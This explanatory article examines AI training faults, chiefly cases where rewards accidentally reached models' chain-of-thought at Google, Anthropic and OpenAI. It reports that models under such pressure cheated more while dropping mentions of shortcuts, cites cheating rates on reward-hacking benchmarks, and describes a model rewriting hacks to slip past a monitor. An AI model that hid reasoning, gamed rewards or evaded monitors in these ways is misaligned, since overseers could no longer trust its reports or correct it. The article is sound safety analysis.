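Training pushes the model towards the text with the highest reward. The intended code gives the highest reward to good text, while reversing only the whole sum gives it to gibberish. With both reversals, Ziegler and colleagues got fluent but bad text, which they describe as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Anyone who read a few samples could see that something was wrong.

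In October 2024, the developers of common training libraries corrected an error that was much harder to see. It affected gradient accumulation, a technique for training on a batch of text too large for a chip's memory. The program splits the batch into pieces, calculates an adjustment to the model from each piece, and combines the adjustments before applying them. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

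Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, where loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. The other piece has 90 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The correct average for the batch is

(10 × 1.0 + 90 × 3.0) / 100 = 2.8.

The faulty method averaged the two averages instead, which gives (1.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.0. Each token in the short piece then has nine times as much influence on the model as a token in the long one, when every token should count equally.

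If both pieces have 50 tokens, the two methods give the same result, so a test with pieces of equal length would have passed. Real text varies in length, so the fault affected ordinary training. But the loss still fell and the models still worked, so a developer would have needed a correctly trained copy of the same model to see what the fault had changed.

### Google: a penalty that reached the written reasoning

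Some training faults also damage the evidence that engineers use to check a model. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor this text, often with another model, to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

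At Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning too (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). This happened in a small training run that was "not part of any production model", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning.

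An invented example shows how the pressure works. A model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests use only three lists. The model could take a shortcut and store the three correct answers instead of writing code that sorts. Suppose it earns one point for passing the tests and loses one if the grader, the program that scores its work, catches it cheating. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time. A grader that reads only the finished program catches 30% of shortcuts, but one that also reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions there.

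| What the model does | Average reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Average reward if it reads only the program |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to sort the lists | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, the model scores highest by keeping the shortcut and leaving out the sentence that mentions it. If the grader reads only the program, the shortcut still wrongly raises the score, but leaving it out of the reasoning does not, so engineers can find it there and correct the task.

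Over Google's run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures measure different things, but they can be combined if the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the run would then have gone as follows:

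| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | Down about 10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

The model cheated more often under the penalty, but someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Admitted shortcuts fell by 10%, and words related to cheating fell by 61%. Google could see the rise in cheating because it also examined the solutions. The gap between the two declines is odd. Perhaps the model discussed each shortcut more briefly, or stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

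Hack-related statements stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the reasoning visible. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, since training in general would have affected both runs. The size of the effect is less certain, because one small run doesn't reliably predict the effect in a full-scale model.

OpenAI's researchers had produced the same effect deliberately. In *CoT Monitoring*, they made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of the reward. This improved the model's behaviour when optimisation was light, but with more optimisation the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. However, *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on whether reinforcement learning does this kind of damage as inconsistent. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model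 writes in its reasoning.

### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a related fault in the training of several released models. A technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, doing office work, and solving a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

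*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes another such error by the company, which let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Commenters added that the problem affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and fewer for Opus 4.8.

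The 8% error may have affected the reward in some tasks but not in others. If a program checks only whether an office task is complete, it gives the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand, so the fault would stay dormant. One commenter doubted for this reason that the error had done anything. But according to Anthropic's report, the exposed code sometimes included preference models, which rate an output roughly as a person would. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an answer whose reasoning reveals cheating.

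OpenAI found its own cases by building a system to detect the fault and scanning past training runs with it. It showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When the company reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, that measure was again unaffected.

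Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a rare one. Suppose that the model mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader marks it down each time. These would make up

0.1% × 1.5% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or about one in 67,000. The average scores would hardly move, but the training was so large that the model might still learn to leave the goal out of its reasoning. Redwood puts the chance that the fault made OpenAI's models suppress something of this kind at about 3%. If it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress, but OpenAI would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals.

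Engineers could have found these faults with ordinary software checks. The critique of Anthropic suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of samples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. But the reader has to know that the reasoning should be absent, and the chance of seeing an error that affects 0.01% of samples is only about 1%. An automated check can cover far more samples by changing only the reasoning in each one and testing whether the score stays the same, as it should. The critique estimates that a reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks to set up.

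### When the test is at fault

Tests can also run normally without measuring what engineers think they measure. Anthropic's September 2026 account describes cybersecurity tests in which the company told the models they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

A test that cannot tell a good model from a bad one is harder to notice than a faulty network connection, which engineers can check for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing model that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. If the coin is also there in the test levels, the model passes every time. CrowdStrike's tests had the same weakness, because the 21st field always held a wildcard.

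A fault can even raise a test score. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a 1,000-question test, but 200 of the questions are accidentally included in its training data, so it gets all of those right. Its score rises to (200 + 0.7 × 800) / 1,000, or 76%, although it is no better at anything else. Engineers tend to investigate a sudden fall in a score, but they may accept a six-point rise as progress. Anthropic uses canary strings, distinctive text that marks a document as test material, to help exclude public tests from training data. If that filter stopped working, the most visible result would be higher scores.

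Anthropic also keeps certain checks out of training, including a monitor that looks for reward hacking in training episodes. In a trial, the monitor flagged about 90% of sample hacks often enough to raise a severe warning. One of those it missed was a wrong answer that the model stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the detected hacks to make them harder to spot. No hack fell below the threshold for a severe warning after a single rewrite, but about 40% did when the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning.

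Anthropic considers the 50-attempt trial unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor, so they have no chance to practise evading it. That is reasonable as long as the monitor stays separate from training. But Anthropic had also meant to keep its models' reasoning away from its reward code, and a technical error exposed the reasoning to that code during the training of several models.

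### How far the comparison with software holds

Reward code, data filters and test settings are ordinary software and configuration. Engineers can review them, record what they do and test them with unusual values, just as they can with a firewall rule. Faults in them closely resemble those behind the outages, and the repairs are much the same. The comparison is weaker once a fault has changed the model's weights.

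Knight could have removed Power Peg by deleting certain lines of code. A model's habit of keeping quiet about shortcuts can't be removed that way, because it comes from weights that also affect much of what the model does well. The habit is also a matter of degree. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) treats such traits as rates that rise and fall during training, and tries to measure which pressures change them. More training might cut a bad habit from 5% of answers to 0.1%, but nobody could then check a specific place in the model to confirm that it was gone. Testers also cannot list a model's habits in advance, so they cannot measure what share they have tested, as they can with branch coverage for code.

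When Cloudflare turned off its firewall in 2019, traffic recovered within two minutes. Correcting a laboratory's reward code improves future training, but any model already trained with the faulty code keeps what it learned. The laboratory can return to a copy of the model from before the fault and train again, or try to suppress the habit with further training, which may only hide it.

The effect may also pass to later models. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could learn to leave things out of its reasoning even though its own graders never saw that reasoning. Ariane 5 similarly inherited a fault from Ariane 4, but its engineers could at least read the inherited code.

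It is also hard to tell how much of a model's behaviour is due to a fault. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning even when training goes as planned. It also predicts that reasoning will become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Redwood suspects that ordinary effects like these matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Reasoning that is little use for monitoring is therefore weak evidence of a bug, and fixing every bug would not guarantee useful reasoning.

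One advantage AI models have over most software is that people test them constantly. Developers and outside organisations put each new model through thousands of tasks, whereas nobody at Knight tested Power Peg for seven years after its counting function broke. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan that uses 17 benchmarks. Its test of reward hacking has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic also checks its training tasks before using them. It found and corrected many faults this way but missed some.

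A few hundred test runs are good at exposing common behaviour. If a training fault raised a model's rate of cheating from 20% to 40%, they would clearly show the increase, even if nobody knew about the fault. But, like a small trial release, they would probably miss bad behaviour that appears in only one task in 10,000.

Repeated testing also covers only what people have thought to measure. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

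Ordinary use can reveal some faults that testing misses. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model for complex work, not in its evaluations. It then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, but deliberately did not copy the situations where staff had seen it. If the model now behaves better in those situations, it has learned something more general than how to pass the new tasks.
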